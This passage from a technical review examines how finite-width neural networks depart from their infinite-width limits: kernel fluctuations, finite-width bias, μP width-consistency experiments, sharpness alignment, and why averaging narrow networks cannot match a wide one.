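In the lazy limit, the NTK keeps its random initial value, and the loop disappears. Bordelon and Pehlevan subtract the network's initial output here because, under their scaling, that output would diverge as γ goes to zero. The remaining noise comes only from the kernel, and its only effect is to make the learning speed random.

Consider a single mode with target y. Let the learning speed K have mean λ and variance κ/N. A network with speed K has the error y e^(−Kt). If K differs from λ by a small amount ε, the error changes by −εt y e^(−λt), so the prediction variance is

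(κy²t²/N) · e^(−2λt).

The variance starts at zero, peaks at t = 1/λ and then decays, because every network eventually learns the mode. With N = 100 and κ = λ = y = 1, the peak variance is 0.00135. This gives a standard deviation of 0.037, which is a tenth of the error remaining at that time.

The spread of speeds also raises the average error. If K is Gaussian, the mean error is

y · exp(−λt + κt²/(2N)).

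For the same values, this gives:

| Time t | Error at infinite width | Extra mean error at N = 100 | Extra as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.0018 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.0027 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0009 | 13% |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.00003 | 65% |

The extra error is largest in absolute terms at about t = 2, when it is 2% of the remaining error. At t = 10 it has reached 65%, but by then the mean error is below 0.0001. Relative error can thus grow throughout training while absolute error vanishes, so the loss curves of two widths for this mode would separate on a logarithmic scale but merge on a linear one.

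The 65% comes from the full Gaussian average. The leading term of the series in 1/N, κt²/(2N), gives 50% at t = 10, so the plain series is accurate only while t is well below √(N/κ), which is 10 in this example. For long times, Bordelon and Pehlevan recommend writing the error as y e^(−r) and expanding r, rather than the error itself, in powers of 1/N. Since dr/dt = K, a small change in K changes r in proportion, but it changes the error through a product of two fluctuating quantities. Treating r this way gives the Gaussian formula.

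The Gaussian approximation predicts that the mean error rises again after t = λN/κ = 100, because it gives some networks a negative learning speed. With a single training example, the actual speed is a squared gradient, so it can't be negative. If K is instead the average of N independent exponential variables, with the same mean and variance, the exact mean error is (1 + t/N)^(−N). This is 60% above the infinite-width limit at t = 10, so the choice of distribution matters little up to that time.

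The example also assumes that the average speed is λ at every width. In general it may shift by K¹/N, where K¹ is a constant that depends on the architecture. To first order in 1/N, the expected squared error then exceeds its limit by

(2y²t/N) · (κt − K¹) · e^(−2λt).

With K¹ = 0, half of this is initialization variance and half is finite-width bias. If K¹ is positive, narrow networks are ahead until t = K¹/κ and behind afterwards. If K¹ is negative, they are behind throughout. Bordelon and Pehlevan suspect the negative case is the usual one, because feature kernels tend to shrink as signals pass through the layers of a finite network, but they had no general proof.

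### Leaks between modes

With several modes, random initialization changes the eigenfunctions of the kernel as well as its speeds. A step that should correct one mode then also disturbs another. Suppose the target lies entirely in a fast mode with λ = 1, that there is also a slow mode with λ = 0.1, and that the finite network's kernel has an entry of 0.05 linking the two, where the limit has zero. To first order, the slow mode picks up an error of size

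0.05 · (e^(−0.1t) − e^(−t))/0.9.

At t = 20 this is 0.0075, while the infinitely wide network has an error of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Learning the fast mode has moved the finite network's slow mode away from its target value of zero, and the network can correct that only at the slow rate. The absolute gap between the widths still vanishes, but the time it takes depends on the slowest mode disturbed in this way, even if the target has no component in that mode.

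Bordelon and Pehlevan tested their equation for these coupled modes on 500 ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, which they trained with γ = 0.05 on ten random examples. The equation matched the measured variance of each mode and the total variance. The variances did not follow the order of the modes' eigenvalues or of their shares of the target, because each mode's variance depends on its gaps to all the others.

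### Why feature learning lowers the final variance

In the lazy case the kernel's randomness lasts for the whole of training. With feature learning it can shrink, and the linear network shows how. The conserved quantity from the lazy calculation becomes K² − 4γ²f², with γ² in place of 1/N, and it stays constant in each network whatever its width. Every network ends with f = y. Apart from the small effect of the initial output, its final kernel therefore satisfies

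K_final² = K_initial² + 4γ²y².

The second term is the same for every network. As it grows, differences in the first term matter less. The initial kernel has mean 2 and variance 4/N, and the final variance is

4/(N(1 + γ²y²)).

When γy = 2 and N = 100, the kernel begins at 2 with a standard deviation of 0.2 and ends at 4.47 with a standard deviation of 0.09. The standard deviation falls from 10% of the mean to 2%.

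The fresh noise κ, by contrast, increases during training. For this network it equals 4 + 8γ²f², which rises from 4 to 36 because feature learning also makes individual neurons more unequal. If every network received the infinite-width error signal, the final standard deviation at N = 100 would be 0.6. The actual value is far smaller because each network's own error drives its learning. A network that starts with a large kernel reduces its error quickly, so its kernel has less time to grow than one that starts small. The D term in the formula for Σ accounts for this correction.

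The same pattern appeared in a nonlinear test. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained 1,000 networks with one hidden layer of 256 tanh neurons on a single example, at several values of γ, and tracked the prediction on a second input whose overlap with the first was one half. The average kernel and prediction stayed close to the infinite-width curves. The squared deviations of all the order parameters fell as 1/N, and the measured variances agreed well with the propagator. As γ increased, the variance of the training error peaked earlier and at a lower value. The variance of the NTK rose for a while, then dropped below the level it keeps in lazy training. When they computed κ separately, it increased with γ, as in the linear network, so the reduction in variance had to come from the way fluctuations combine over time.

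The variance of the training error ends at zero in this setting because each network fits its one example exactly, but predictions on the second input still vary. In the lazy limit, the final prediction there is y times the kernel entry linking the two inputs, divided by the entry for the training example alone, and both entries are random. The remaining variance was lower in networks with larger γ. Bordelon and Pehlevan suggest that this could explain why earlier experiments had found less variance between feature-learning networks than between lazy ones. A single training example is weak evidence for such a general claim. In their later calculations for linear networks, the variance grows with the number of examples, though larger γ still reduces it.

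### Why the peak can rise in deep networks

With one hidden layer, the kernel of the inputs never changes, so noise can reach the features only through the error. In deeper networks, noise can also reach them through other layers. The preactivations of layer ℓ are the sum of an initial random part, whose covariance is the feature kernel of the layer below, and a learned part, which is proportional to γ and contains the same kernel. A deviation in that kernel therefore affects both parts. Gradients also carry noise from the output towards the input. The NTK sums the products of feature and gradient kernels over all layers, so it contains the noise from both kernels.

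Bordelon and Pehlevan calculated the propagator for linear networks of depth 4 trained on one example and compared it with simulations. Stronger feature learning could raise the peak variance of the training error, the opposite of the two-layer result, and it widened the difference in kernel variance between layers. But the kernels became less noisy relative to their means, and the final variance of the NTK, divided by its squared mean, fell as γ increased.

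The equations suggest why both can happen. Increasing γ strengthens the links that pass noise between layers, and it also strengthens the feedback through the error that pulls networks back together. The links act as soon as the features start to move, but the feedback takes longer because a network that is ahead must first reduce its error. Deep networks can therefore spread out more in the middle of training and still finish with relatively similar kernels. The calculation doesn't separate the two effects, so this remains an interpretation. Whether richer networks stay closer to their limit depends on what one measures. They do in all of these examples when measured by the signal-to-noise ratio of the kernels, but not when measured by the largest gap in the training error.

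Bordelon and Pehlevan chose linear networks of depth 4 because the preactivations stay Gaussian, so the derivatives in κ and D have exact formulas. These networks leave out much of what makes deep networks useful, but for a deep nonlinear network, one would have to estimate every entry by sampling neurons.

### Large learning rates

The theory so far assumes very small training steps. With step size η and kernel K, gradient descent multiplies a small error by 1 − ηK at each step, so the error grows if K exceeds 2/η. In many networks trained with large steps, feature learning increases the kernel until it reaches this threshold and then hovers there, which is called the edge of stability. The predictions oscillate, and we might expect small differences between networks to grow along with the oscillations.

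For a linear network with one hidden layer and one example, the equations for a single step are

f_(t+1) = f_t + ηK_tΔ_t + η²γ²f_tΔ_t²

K_(t+1) = K_t + 4ηγ²f_tΔ_t + η²γ²Δ_t²K_t.

With very small steps and y = 1, the kernel would end at 2√(1 + γ²). Training can reach this value stably only if it is below 2/η, which requires γ to be less than roughly 1/η. For η = 0.2, the threshold is 10, which the final kernel would reach at γ = 4.9.

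Bordelon and Pehlevan trained ensembles of networks with N = 500 on both sides of this critical value. In both cases, the average kernel followed the infinite-width prediction, including the oscillations around 2/η. The variance between networks decreased during training, even after the kernel reached the threshold. Finite networks can therefore stay close to the infinite-width limit at the edge of stability.

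In this model, the two equations above hold exactly for each network at any width, so N matters only through the random initial values of f and K. The experiment shows that oscillations need not amplify initial differences. It can't show whether they would amplify the noise from additional layers or further examples, because the model has neither.

### Rigour and cost

Bordelon and Pehlevan derived their equations with the rigour usual in physics. They assume that the probability of q concentrates around a single peak, that the matrix of second derivatives is invertible there, and that the terms they drop are as small as their power of N suggests. A proof would need further conditions to guarantee these properties. They also hold the training time and the number of examples fixed as N grows, and they leave out the random choice of training batches. In their simulations, the leading-order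 formula became inaccurate once the number of examples was comparable to the width.

Memory and computation are a more immediate obstacle. For P examples and T time steps, a feature kernel that compares two examples at two times has P²T² entries. The propagator describes the covariance of every entry with every other, so the calculation has to store and invert a matrix with on the order of P⁴T⁴ entries. Ten examples and 100 time steps already give 10¹² entries, or four terabytes at four bytes each. Doubling the number of examples multiplies this by 16. Networks with one hidden layer need much less memory and computation because they use kernels only at equal times. These requirements largely explain why the tests are so small.

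The shift in the mean is even harder to calculate, because it requires the third derivatives of S as well as the full propagator. Bordelon and Pehlevan give a general formula for the shift but evaluate it only in simple cases. The shift mattered when they trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, but they measured it there instead of calculating it.

The theory has been easier to extend at infinite width than at finite width. In their work on transfer learning, Lauditi and colleagues simulate the representative neuron through two successive tasks and report that the results predict the behaviour of wide but finite networks. Huang and Deng list a quantitative theory of the transition from lazy training to feature learning in realistic finite networks among the open problems. The propagator describes this transition at any γ, but only in networks small enough for the matrix to fit in memory.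 For larger networks, the available method is to train the same architecture at several widths and compare the results.

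## How far into training do networks of different widths agree?

Vyas and colleagues tested how closely practical networks follow the infinite-width limit with feature learning. They trained μP networks of several widths on the same examples in the same order. The main runs used online training, so they did not repeat examples.

| Data | Network | Length of training | Width at which the loss curves nearly coincide |
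|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m: 5 million small images, 10 classes | ResNet-18 | One pass | About 128 |
| ImageNet: about 1 million photographs, 1,000 classes | ResNet-18 | Four passes with heavy augmentation | About 512 |
| Wikitext-103: Wikipedia articles | Transformer, 4 layers | One pass | About 4,000 |
| C4: text from the web | GPT-style transformer | 2.5 billion tokens | None given |

ResNet-18 is a convolutional network with 18 layers and skip connections. Augmentation alters each photograph at random before it enters the network, which keeps four passes through ImageNet close to online training. The Wikitext-103 transformer learned to fill in masked pieces of text. The C4 model was a widened version of a network with 125 million parameters, and the group couldn't study it further because computing time was limited.

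All three widths are within the range practitioners use. GPT-3, for example, has a width of 12,288. But Vyas and colleagues use "consistency" to mean only that sufficiently wide networks nearly always give values in the same narrow range, and they don't say how narrow. The widths in the table are readings from plotted curves, and a stricter standard for agreement would give larger widths.

The ImageNet result also covers only the early part of the learning rate schedule, which was designed for 50 passes. After four passes the learning rate was still at about 99% of its peak, so the result doesn't show whether the agreement at N = 512 lasts once the rate falls. On CIFAR-5m the schedule ended with the single pass, so the agreement there extends through the whole decay.

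### Agreement in predictions and features

Networks with the same loss can still make different predictions. For example, two classifiers that are each wrong on a different tenth of the images have the same error rate but disagree on up to a fifth of them. Vyas and colleagues therefore also tracked the logit of the correct answer, which is the raw score that the network turns into a probability, on fixed test examples. The root-mean-square distance between each network's logits and those of the widest network shrank steadily with width on CIFAR-5m, ImageNet and Wikitext-103. The distances were nearly the same in ImageNet networks whose initial output they set to zero, so random initial outputs seem to explain little of the distance there.

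The hidden layers also agreed across widths. For CIFAR-5m, histograms of the preactivations in the last block of eight ResNets at each width were Gaussian before training. After training they were clearly non-Gaussian, but they still nearly coincided across widths. This rules out the trivial explanation that the networks match because they are very lazy and all keep their initial features. In the Wikitext-103 transformers, the preactivations stayed roughly Gaussian, but their mean and spread changed. The attention matrices, which record how much each position in a text draws on every other position, also approached those of the widest model.

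With small batches of 32 images and a high learning rate, the loss on CIFAR-5m is noisy and jumps from step to step. Early in training, even these jumps matched across μP networks of different widths, whereas under the standard parameterization they differed in timing and size.

### When the curves separate

On ImageNet, Wikitext-103 and C4, the loss curves of all but the smallest widths coincide at first. The narrower networks then gradually fall behind the widest one, starting with the narrowest. On CIFAR-5m, the curves for widths of 128 and above stay together to the end of the pass. The widths in the table therefore depend on the length of training, and matching the widest network through a second pass of Wikitext-103 might well require a width above 4,000.

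How much extra agreement does a wider network buy? Suppose that the gap to the limit grows as a·t^p/N, where a and p are constants. It reaches a tolerance ε at the time

t = (εN/a)^(1/p).

Doubling the width doubles this time if p = 1, but extends it by only about 40% if p = 2. The time also depends on ε, because a network departs from the limit smoothly rather than at a particular moment.

Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, estimated p for μP convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, using a network of width 4,096 to stand in for the infinite-width limit. Over ten passes through the data, p was above 0.6 for the gap in the loss and about 2 for the gap in the largest eigenvalue of the NTK. If both gaps also shrank as 1/N, doubling the width would make the losses agree for at most three times as long, and the NTK eigenvalues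 for 40% longer, as above. However, the 1/N scaling comes from the leading-order theory, and Vyas and colleagues found that the losses on ImageNet and Wikitext-103 did not follow it late in training.

### What counts as a harder task

Vyas and colleagues say that harder tasks need larger widths, and they count ImageNet and language modelling as harder than CIFAR-5m. The ranking is plausible, but they have no measure of difficulty that is independent of the result. Their tasks also differ in architecture, optimizer and number of training steps. N is the number of channels in a ResNet but the length of a vector in a transformer, so a width of 4,000 for a transformer against 128 for a ResNet doesn't mean that text is about thirty times as hard. The share of the target in slow NTK modes would be an independent measure, but they did not rank their tasks by it.

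A cleaner comparison holds everything fixed except the images and their labels. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks*, trained a ResNet with 20 layers on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images of the same size but a hundred classes. They used identical settings and eight random starts at each width. Their accuracies correspond to these test errors:

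| Width relative to the usual network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.8% | 41.8% |
| 1 | 8.4% | 32.8% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 28.0% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 24.3% |

The last doubling of width removes a similar share of the remaining error on CIFAR-10 (14%, or 0.9 percentage points) and CIFAR-100 (13%, or 3.7 points). The first doubling removes a larger share on CIFAR-10 (28%) than on CIFAR-100 (21%). A task with more error left has more room for a visible gap between widths, which may explain part of the apparent effect of task difficulty. These networks saw their images many times and did not use μP, so their numbers can't be compared with those of Vyas and colleagues.

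### The widest network as a stand-in for the limit

All the distances so far are distances to the widest network that somebody could afford to train. The error this introduces is easy to estimate. Let the loss at width N exceed its limit by C·N^(−β), and let M be the width of the widest network. The measured gap is then

C·(N^(−β) − M^(−β)),

which is too small by a fraction (N/M)^β of the true gap. With β = 1, a network half as wide as the widest one shows half of its true gap, and a network an eighth as wide shows 88% of it. With β = 1/2 the figures are only 29% and 65%. The widest network itself has no measured gap at all, so the curves always seem to converge as N approaches M.

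Comparing the logits of two networks overstates the noise, because both networks vary randomly. If predictions at width N have variance v/N around a common mean, the difference between independent networks of widths N and M has variance v/N + v/M. For N = M/2, the root-mean-square distance between the networks is 22% larger than the narrower network's distance from the mean. The comparison also understates the systematic lag. Both errors matter more late in training, when the widest network has also moved away from the limit.

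Vyas and colleagues point out that a quantity measured at successive widths can change by less and less without ever approaching a limit, just as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows forever although its terms go to zero. A loss that falls with every increase in width must approach a limit because it can't go below zero, but this argument doesn't apply to logits and kernels, which have no such lower bound. The group took the good fit of a power law to the losses as evidence that a limit exists.

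For very short runs, one can calculate the infinite-width limit directly instead of approximating it with the widest network. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) compares finite networks with the update equations of their infinite-width limits, starting both from the same initial output. Over 100 random initializations, μP networks stayed closer to their limit than networks in the standard or NTK parameterization after two, five and ten training steps. Ten steps are too few to show the separation late in training, so studies of long runs still need the widest network as an approximation of the limit.

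### Curvature stays aligned while losses separate

Surprisingly, the best learning rate under μP is often nearly the same at all widths, even at points in training when wider networks have clearly lower loss. Noci and colleagues looked for a property of training that stays the same across widths even though the loss differs, and found one in the curvature of the loss.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its largest eigenvalue, the sharpness, is the curvature in the most strongly curved direction. Training reaches the edge of stability when the sharpness equals 2/η, where η is the learning rate. In the version of μP that Noci and colleagues use, the learning rate is proportional to the width N, so they multiply the Hessian by N before comparing widths.

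Noci and colleagues call a quantity super consistent if it is close to its limit at realistic widths and stays close over a sustained period of training. They trained a two-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs at different widths. The sharpness followed nearly the same curve at every width and rose to about the same threshold, while the losses drifted apart. In the runs that used a network of width 4,096 as a stand-in for the infinite-width limit, the gap in sharpness shrank towards zero as training went on. Vyas and colleagues had also seen the sharpness agree across widths, but in a run of only a few hundred steps.

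Most of these runs repeated the same images, so memorization could have caused some of the separation in the losses. It can't be the whole cause, because in a run with a single pass through CIFAR-10, the losses had already begun to separate while the sharpness remained at its threshold.

Networks of different widths probably reach similar sharpness because training corrects differences in it. Feature learning tends to increase sharpness below the stability threshold, and oscillations tend to reduce it above the threshold, so networks that get there at different times end up at the same value. No similar mechanism brings their losses together, so a network that learns slightly more slowly falls further behind.

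This leaves the largest NTK eigenvalue, whose gap between widths grew faster than the gap in the loss. With squared error, once a network fits its data, this eigenvalue equals the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, so it would be odd for only one of them to differ between widths. But these networks used the cross-entropy loss, which penalizes a low probability for the correct class. With two classes, an example classified with probability p contributes to the curvature with weight p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.0475 at p = 0.95. If two networks have the same sharpness but one is that much more confident, its NTK eigenvalue must be nearly twice as large. A gap in the loss would then produce a gap in the NTK even though the sharpness agrees.

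That explanation is an inference from the formula. Noci and colleagues instead suspect that the stabilizing effect of the oscillations is the cause. They dismiss the weighting because they expect it to approach the identity matrix as predictions improve, but in their formula it goes to zero when predictions become certain.

The vanishing weight would also explain how the alignment ends. When Noci and colleagues trained for longer, the sharpness eventually fell, and it fell earlier in wider networks, which fit the data sooner. The best learning rate then shifted slightly with width. Random changes to the images delayed this phase. Smaller eigenvalues of the Hessian already differed between widths early in training, and they settled at lower values in narrow networks.

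The sharpness also aligned across widths in residual networks during one pass through ImageNet, and in a two-layer transformer during 20 passes through WikiText-2, a small text dataset. Estimating Hessians takes a lot of compute, and the group tested nothing larger. Within this range, a narrow network can still be used to find a good learning rate for a wide one after its loss has stopped predicting the wide one's loss.

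### Longer language-model runs

The C4 run of 2.5 billion tokens is short by present standards. Zhang and colleagues used more tokens to train transformers in the style of LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. They trained models of six widths, from 512 to 3,072, with eight random seeds per width. Each model had 32 layers and was trained on 10 billion tokens, which is about 66 per parameter for the narrowest model but fewer than three for the widest, so the wide models stopped early in training.

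Zhang and colleagues plot the losses without giving the size of the gaps, but they do give figures for how reliable the gradients are. They averaged the gradient at the last block over eight sequences of text, did the same for eight other sequences, and counted how often the two averages pointed in opposing directions. After 1 billion tokens this happened in 0.32% of trials at N = 512 and in 0.037% at N = 3,072. After 9 billion tokens the rates were 0.15% and 0.017%. At both times, the narrow model's rate was about 8.6 times the wide model's. By this measure the relative gap between the widths did not grow, but the measure concerns noise in the gradient and can't replace a comparison of the losses.

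Every model also had the same peak learning rate and the same spread of initial weights. The runs used Adam, for which μP would have divided the learning rate of the hidden layers by six as the width grew from N = 512 to N = 3,072. Any gap between the models therefore reflects both finite width and a difference in how strongly they learn features.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two public models from the Pythia family, which both have 32 layers but have widths of 2,560 and 4,096. Their perplexities on WikiText-2 (the exponential of the average loss per token) were 17.7 and 15.9, a difference of 0.11 in loss at the end of training. This comparison uses only one model at each width and doesn't show when their losses began to differ.

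None of these language-model results isolates the effect of width over a long run. Training with μP would help, but may not isolate it completely. According to *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025), the assumptions behind μP held only briefly at the start of training in experiments with LLaMA models and ResNets. One assumption concerns how much a weight update changes a layer's output. Each update sums contributions from all B tokens in a batch. If the tokens' hidden vectors are unrelated, a token's own contribution to the change in its output is of order N, the width, while the other tokens' contributions have random signs and add up to order √(BN). The token's own contribution dominates only if N is larger than B, as it is when width goes to infinity at a fixed batch size.

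The LLaMA batches contained B = 1,048,576 tokens. At a width of N = 2,048, the other tokens' contribution to a step's effect on a given token would outweigh that token's own by a factor of √(B/N), or about 23. At a width of 8,192, the factor would be about 11. The effect of a step then depends on width in a way that μP doesn't correct. The μP scaling holds early in training, when the tokens are strongly correlated and their contributions add up much as in a small batch, but it stops holding as the correlation fades. Some of the late gap between widths in a large-batch μP run could therefore come from updates whose strength varies with width, in addition to the finite-width bias and variance that the theory describes.

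## Why can an average of narrow networks not replace a wide one?

Averaging an ensemble of narrow networks removes the variance from random initialization but not the bias from finite width. If finite width only added noise, a large enough ensemble would match one very wide network. Several studies of small networks found that it roughly did, but later experiments on harder tasks showed that an ensemble can fall well short of a wide network.

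### Finite width as noise

In *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019) trained fully connected networks to tell odd from even MNIST digits. They used 10,000 images, each reduced to ten numbers, and 20 random starts per width. Once the networks were wide enough to fit every training image, widening them further slowly reduced the test error of single networks but barely changed the error of the 20-network average. The extra width seemed to help only by reducing the noise from random starts.

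Their explanation starts from the boundary between the two classes, where the output f is zero. A random change δf in the output moves this boundary by a distance of about δf/|∇f|. If the average network's boundary is close to the best possible one, a small shift in either direction raises the error in proportion to the square of the shift. The fluctuations come from the random initial NTK and are of order 1/√N, so the extra error is of order 1/N. Averaging n networks divides this extra error by n. When Geiger and his co-authors fitted the exponent, they found that the extra error fell as about N^(−0.84).

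The same scaling argument allows the average prediction to shift by order 1/N, which can change the error by as much as the noise does. Powers of N alone don't determine which effect is larger. The flat curve indicates that the shift had little effect on this task.

On CIFAR-10, the average was even more accurate than the wide network. Single convolutional networks with 40 to 64 channels classified about 67–72% of test images correctly, while an average of 20 networks with 64 channels reached 80.7%. The best single networks, with 1,280 channels, reached about 77.5%. Twenty networks of 64 channels have as many channels in total as one network of 1,280, but only a twentieth of the weights between hidden layers. Geiger and colleagues concluded that, for a fixed amount of computation, it is best to average several networks of intermediate width.

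Noise alone doesn't explain that result. Averaging removed roughly 10 percentage points of error at 64 channels, but noise of order 1/N would add only about half a point of error at 1,280. The narrow networks must also have been better on average than the wide ones. Geiger and his co-authors suggested that changes in the NTK during training could be the reason. That would fit if widening also weakened feature learning, as it does under the NTK parameterization.

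Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, tested whether the noise behaves differently when features move. They trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and varied the output multiplier α over eleven orders of magnitude. In both lazy and feature training, the typical deviation of one network from the ensemble average fell as 1/√N, and averaging networks of intermediate width helped about as much as widening them.

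With enough training examples, this noise dominates the error. In *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) trained depth-3 ReLU networks to fit polynomials, using 20 training sets and 20 initializations for each setting. On this task, the error of the infinite-width kernel falls as 1/P² with the number of examples P, while the variance due to initialization is of order 1/N, where N is the width. Ignoring constants, the two are equal at P = √N, and the noise dominates beyond that point. For N = 1,000, the crossover is at about 32 examples, and doubling that number takes four times the width.

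Beyond this point a single network is variance-limited, meaning that more than half of its test error comes from initialization variance, and more data helps it less and less. Averaging 20 lazy networks brought the error close to that of an infinitely wide network. Stronger feature learning delayed variance-limited behavior to larger training sets (larger P) but did not prevent it. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) cites several such results as evidence that, in networks with more parameters than they need to fit the data, the main effect of finite width is variance that ensembling removes.

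### One wide network against several narrow ones

Vyas and colleagues compared single networks with ensembles in their μP runs with online data, forming each ensemble by averaging its members' logits. Cross-entropy loss is convex in the logits, so an ensemble's loss can never exceed the average loss of its members. Only the size of the improvement is therefore informative.

At the largest widths, single networks and ensembles had nearly the same loss, and neither averaging nor further widening lowered it much. At smaller widths, averaging lowered the loss, but a single wider network still did better than the ensemble. The bias was much larger than the variance, and the bias was larger on ImageNet and Wikitext-103 than on CIFAR-5m.

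Larger ensembles would not have closed the gap where the bias is several times the variance. On ImageNet, after two passes, the loss was nearly the same for averages of three, four and five networks. Averaging five networks removes four fifths of the variance, so even an unlimited ensemble would add only a quarter of the improvement already seen. For example, if five networks lower the loss by 0.04, no number of networks can lower it by more than about 0.05. This arithmetic is exact for squared error and approximate for cross-entropy.

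The comparison doesn't hold computation fixed. A network twice as wide uses about as much computation per step as four narrow ones. The experiment shows that averaging more narrow networks would not have reached the wide network's loss at that point in training.

Feature learning alone can't explain why the earlier ensembles did so much better, since averaging worked on Fashion-MNIST with and without it. A more likely reason is when training stopped. In the MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and polynomial experiments, the networks trained until they had fitted their examples, however many steps that took. Vyas and his co-authors gave every width the same number of steps and compared the networks while the loss was still falling, so a narrow network that learns more slowly had no time to catch up. This explanation is an inference, because the studies also differ in task difficulty and in whether they repeat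 data.

### Narrow networks learn more slowly

Bordelon and Pehlevan measured such a difference in speed. They trained convolutional networks of depth 6 on CIFAR-10 with the squared error, using μP and ensembles of eight networks at each width. Wider networks had lower training and test error, both singly and after averaging. To compare speeds, they fitted the training loss of each ensemble with an exponential,

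loss ≈ C · e^(−R_N t),

where R_N is the learning rate in the ordinary sense of the word, the speed at which the loss falls, and not the step size. For large N the fitted speed was a linear function of 1/N. At widths of about 100 and below it bent away from the line, as it would if a term in 1/N² had become important.

Suppose the training speed at width N is R_N = R_∞(1 − 20/N). A network of width 400 then needs about 5% more steps than the infinitely wide one to reach a given loss, a network of width 200 needs 11% more, and a network of width 100 needs 25% more, if the linear rule still holds there. Averaging an ensemble doesn't change these figures, because every member tends to train more slowly than the infinitely wide network.

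When Bordelon and Pehlevan multiplied the time axis of each ensemble's training-loss curve by its own R_N, the curves coincided. The averaged narrow networks therefore reached the same losses as the wide ones, but later, though equal losses don't prove that the networks had learned the same things.

The difference in training speed also complicates comparisons of variance. At a fixed time, the wider networks had higher variance relative to their ensemble's error because they were further along in training. They had lower variance, as the theory predicts, when the networks were compared at the same ensemble training accuracy.

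In another experiment, Bordelon and Pehlevan kept the width at 64 and varied the strength of feature learning, γ, in ensembles of ten networks. Larger γ reduced the variance between networks throughout training but hardly changed training or test accuracy, so noise from initialization was evidently not the main limit on the networks' accuracy.

They also trained the same architecture on only 64 images. The fitted speed was then linear in 1/N at every width they tried, and extending the line to 1/N = 0 estimates the speed for an infinitely wide network. They took the contrast with the full dataset as a sign that larger datasets introduce higher-order corrections.

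In the theory, such a delay comes from the two sources of finite-width bias, the shift in the average kernel and the kernel's randomness. For a single training example with error Δ and NTK K, they correspond to the two terms of

d⟨Δ⟩/dt = −⟨K⟩⟨Δ⟩ − Cov(K, Δ).

where ⟨ ⟩ is an average over initializations. The covariance is negative for a positive target, because networks with a large kernel have less error left, so the last term slows learning. Bordelon and Pehlevan suspect that narrow networks also have a smaller average kernel. They did not calculate either term for the CIFAR-10 networks, so the fit shows that there is a delay but not which term causes it.

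### Slower learning with the same eigenvalues

A smaller kernel would mean smaller eigenvalues. Vyas and colleagues found a different pattern, in which the eigenvalues of the averaged kernel hardly depend on width but its eigenvectors do. They approximated the ensemble by a single network that learns with the averaged kernel, which amounts to leaving out the covariance term. If this kernel stays fixed and the network starts from zero, the squared errors left in the modes add up to the loss

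L(t) = Σ yₖ² e^(−2λₖt),

where mode k has target coefficient yₖ and eigenvalue λₖ, and the eigenvalues are in decreasing order. The cumulative power is

C(k) = (y₁² + … + yₖ²) / (sum of all yⱼ²).

C(k) is the share of the target in the k modes that the network learns fastest. If C(k) rises quickly with k, the loss falls quickly.

An example with two modes shows how eigenvectors affect the speed of learning. Let the eigenvalues be 1 and 0.1 at both widths. In the wide network, the target lies entirely along the fast eigenvector, so C(1) = 1. In the narrow network, the eigenvectors have turned by about 18°, which moves 10% of the target's power to the slow mode and lowers C(1) to 0.9. In the wide network's coordinates, the narrow kernel has diagonal entries of 0.91 and 0.19 and an off-diagonal entry of 0.27, but its eigenvalues are still 1 and 0.1. The losses are

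wide: e^(−2t)

narrow: 0.9 e^(−2t) + 0.1 e^(−0.2t).

| Share of the initial loss remaining | Time, wide network | Time, narrow network | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.40 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 1.15 | 1.72 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 1.50 | 3.54 | 2.4 |
| 1% | 2.30 | 11.5 | 5.0 |

The two networks have almost the same loss while the loss is high, but the narrow one takes five times as long to reach 1% of its initial loss because its slow mode has to decay first. A short run would therefore hardly reveal the difference between the kernels. Averaging more networks wouldn't remove this difference, since the narrow network's kernel here is already an average.

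The rotation of the eigenvectors does not necessarily slow a narrow network down. In perturbation theory, the averaged kernel differs from its infinite-width limit by order 1/N, and its eigenvectors rotate by an angle of the same order. If the target lies entirely in the fast mode, any rotation moves some of its power into slower modes, but a 5° rotation moves only 0.8%. If 20% of the target's power is already in the slow mode, the same rotation raises that share to 27% or lowers it to 14%, depending on the direction. For a target spread over many modes, the effect is therefore of order 1/N and can have either sign. Experiments are needed to determine whether narrow kernels are worse aligned with the target.

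The ratio of the times in the table grows from 1.1 to 5, so a rotation doesn't simply stretch the time axis. Reducing all the eigenvalues by the same factor would stretch it, and Bordelon and Pehlevan found a stretched axis on CIFAR-10. Their networks may therefore have had smaller average kernels, as they suspected. However, in their runs on 64 images, the wider networks' errors were better aligned with the average kernel, which suggests rotated eigenvectors. Both changes could be present, and a single fitted rate for each width can't separate them.

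### Tests on polynomials and trained ResNets

Vyas and his co-authors first tested the spectral account on fully connected networks of depth 3 in the lazy regime. The networks learned a quadratic polynomial of inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere in five dimensions, with new data at each step. Wider networks learned faster, even after averaging over an ensemble. The loss of each ensemble closely followed the prediction from its averaged kernel, so leaving out the covariance caused little error. The eigenvalues were similar at all widths, but in narrow networks more of the target lay in modes that are learned slowly. The pattern was the same when the dimension, batch size or task complexity changed, but strong feature learning could weaken it.

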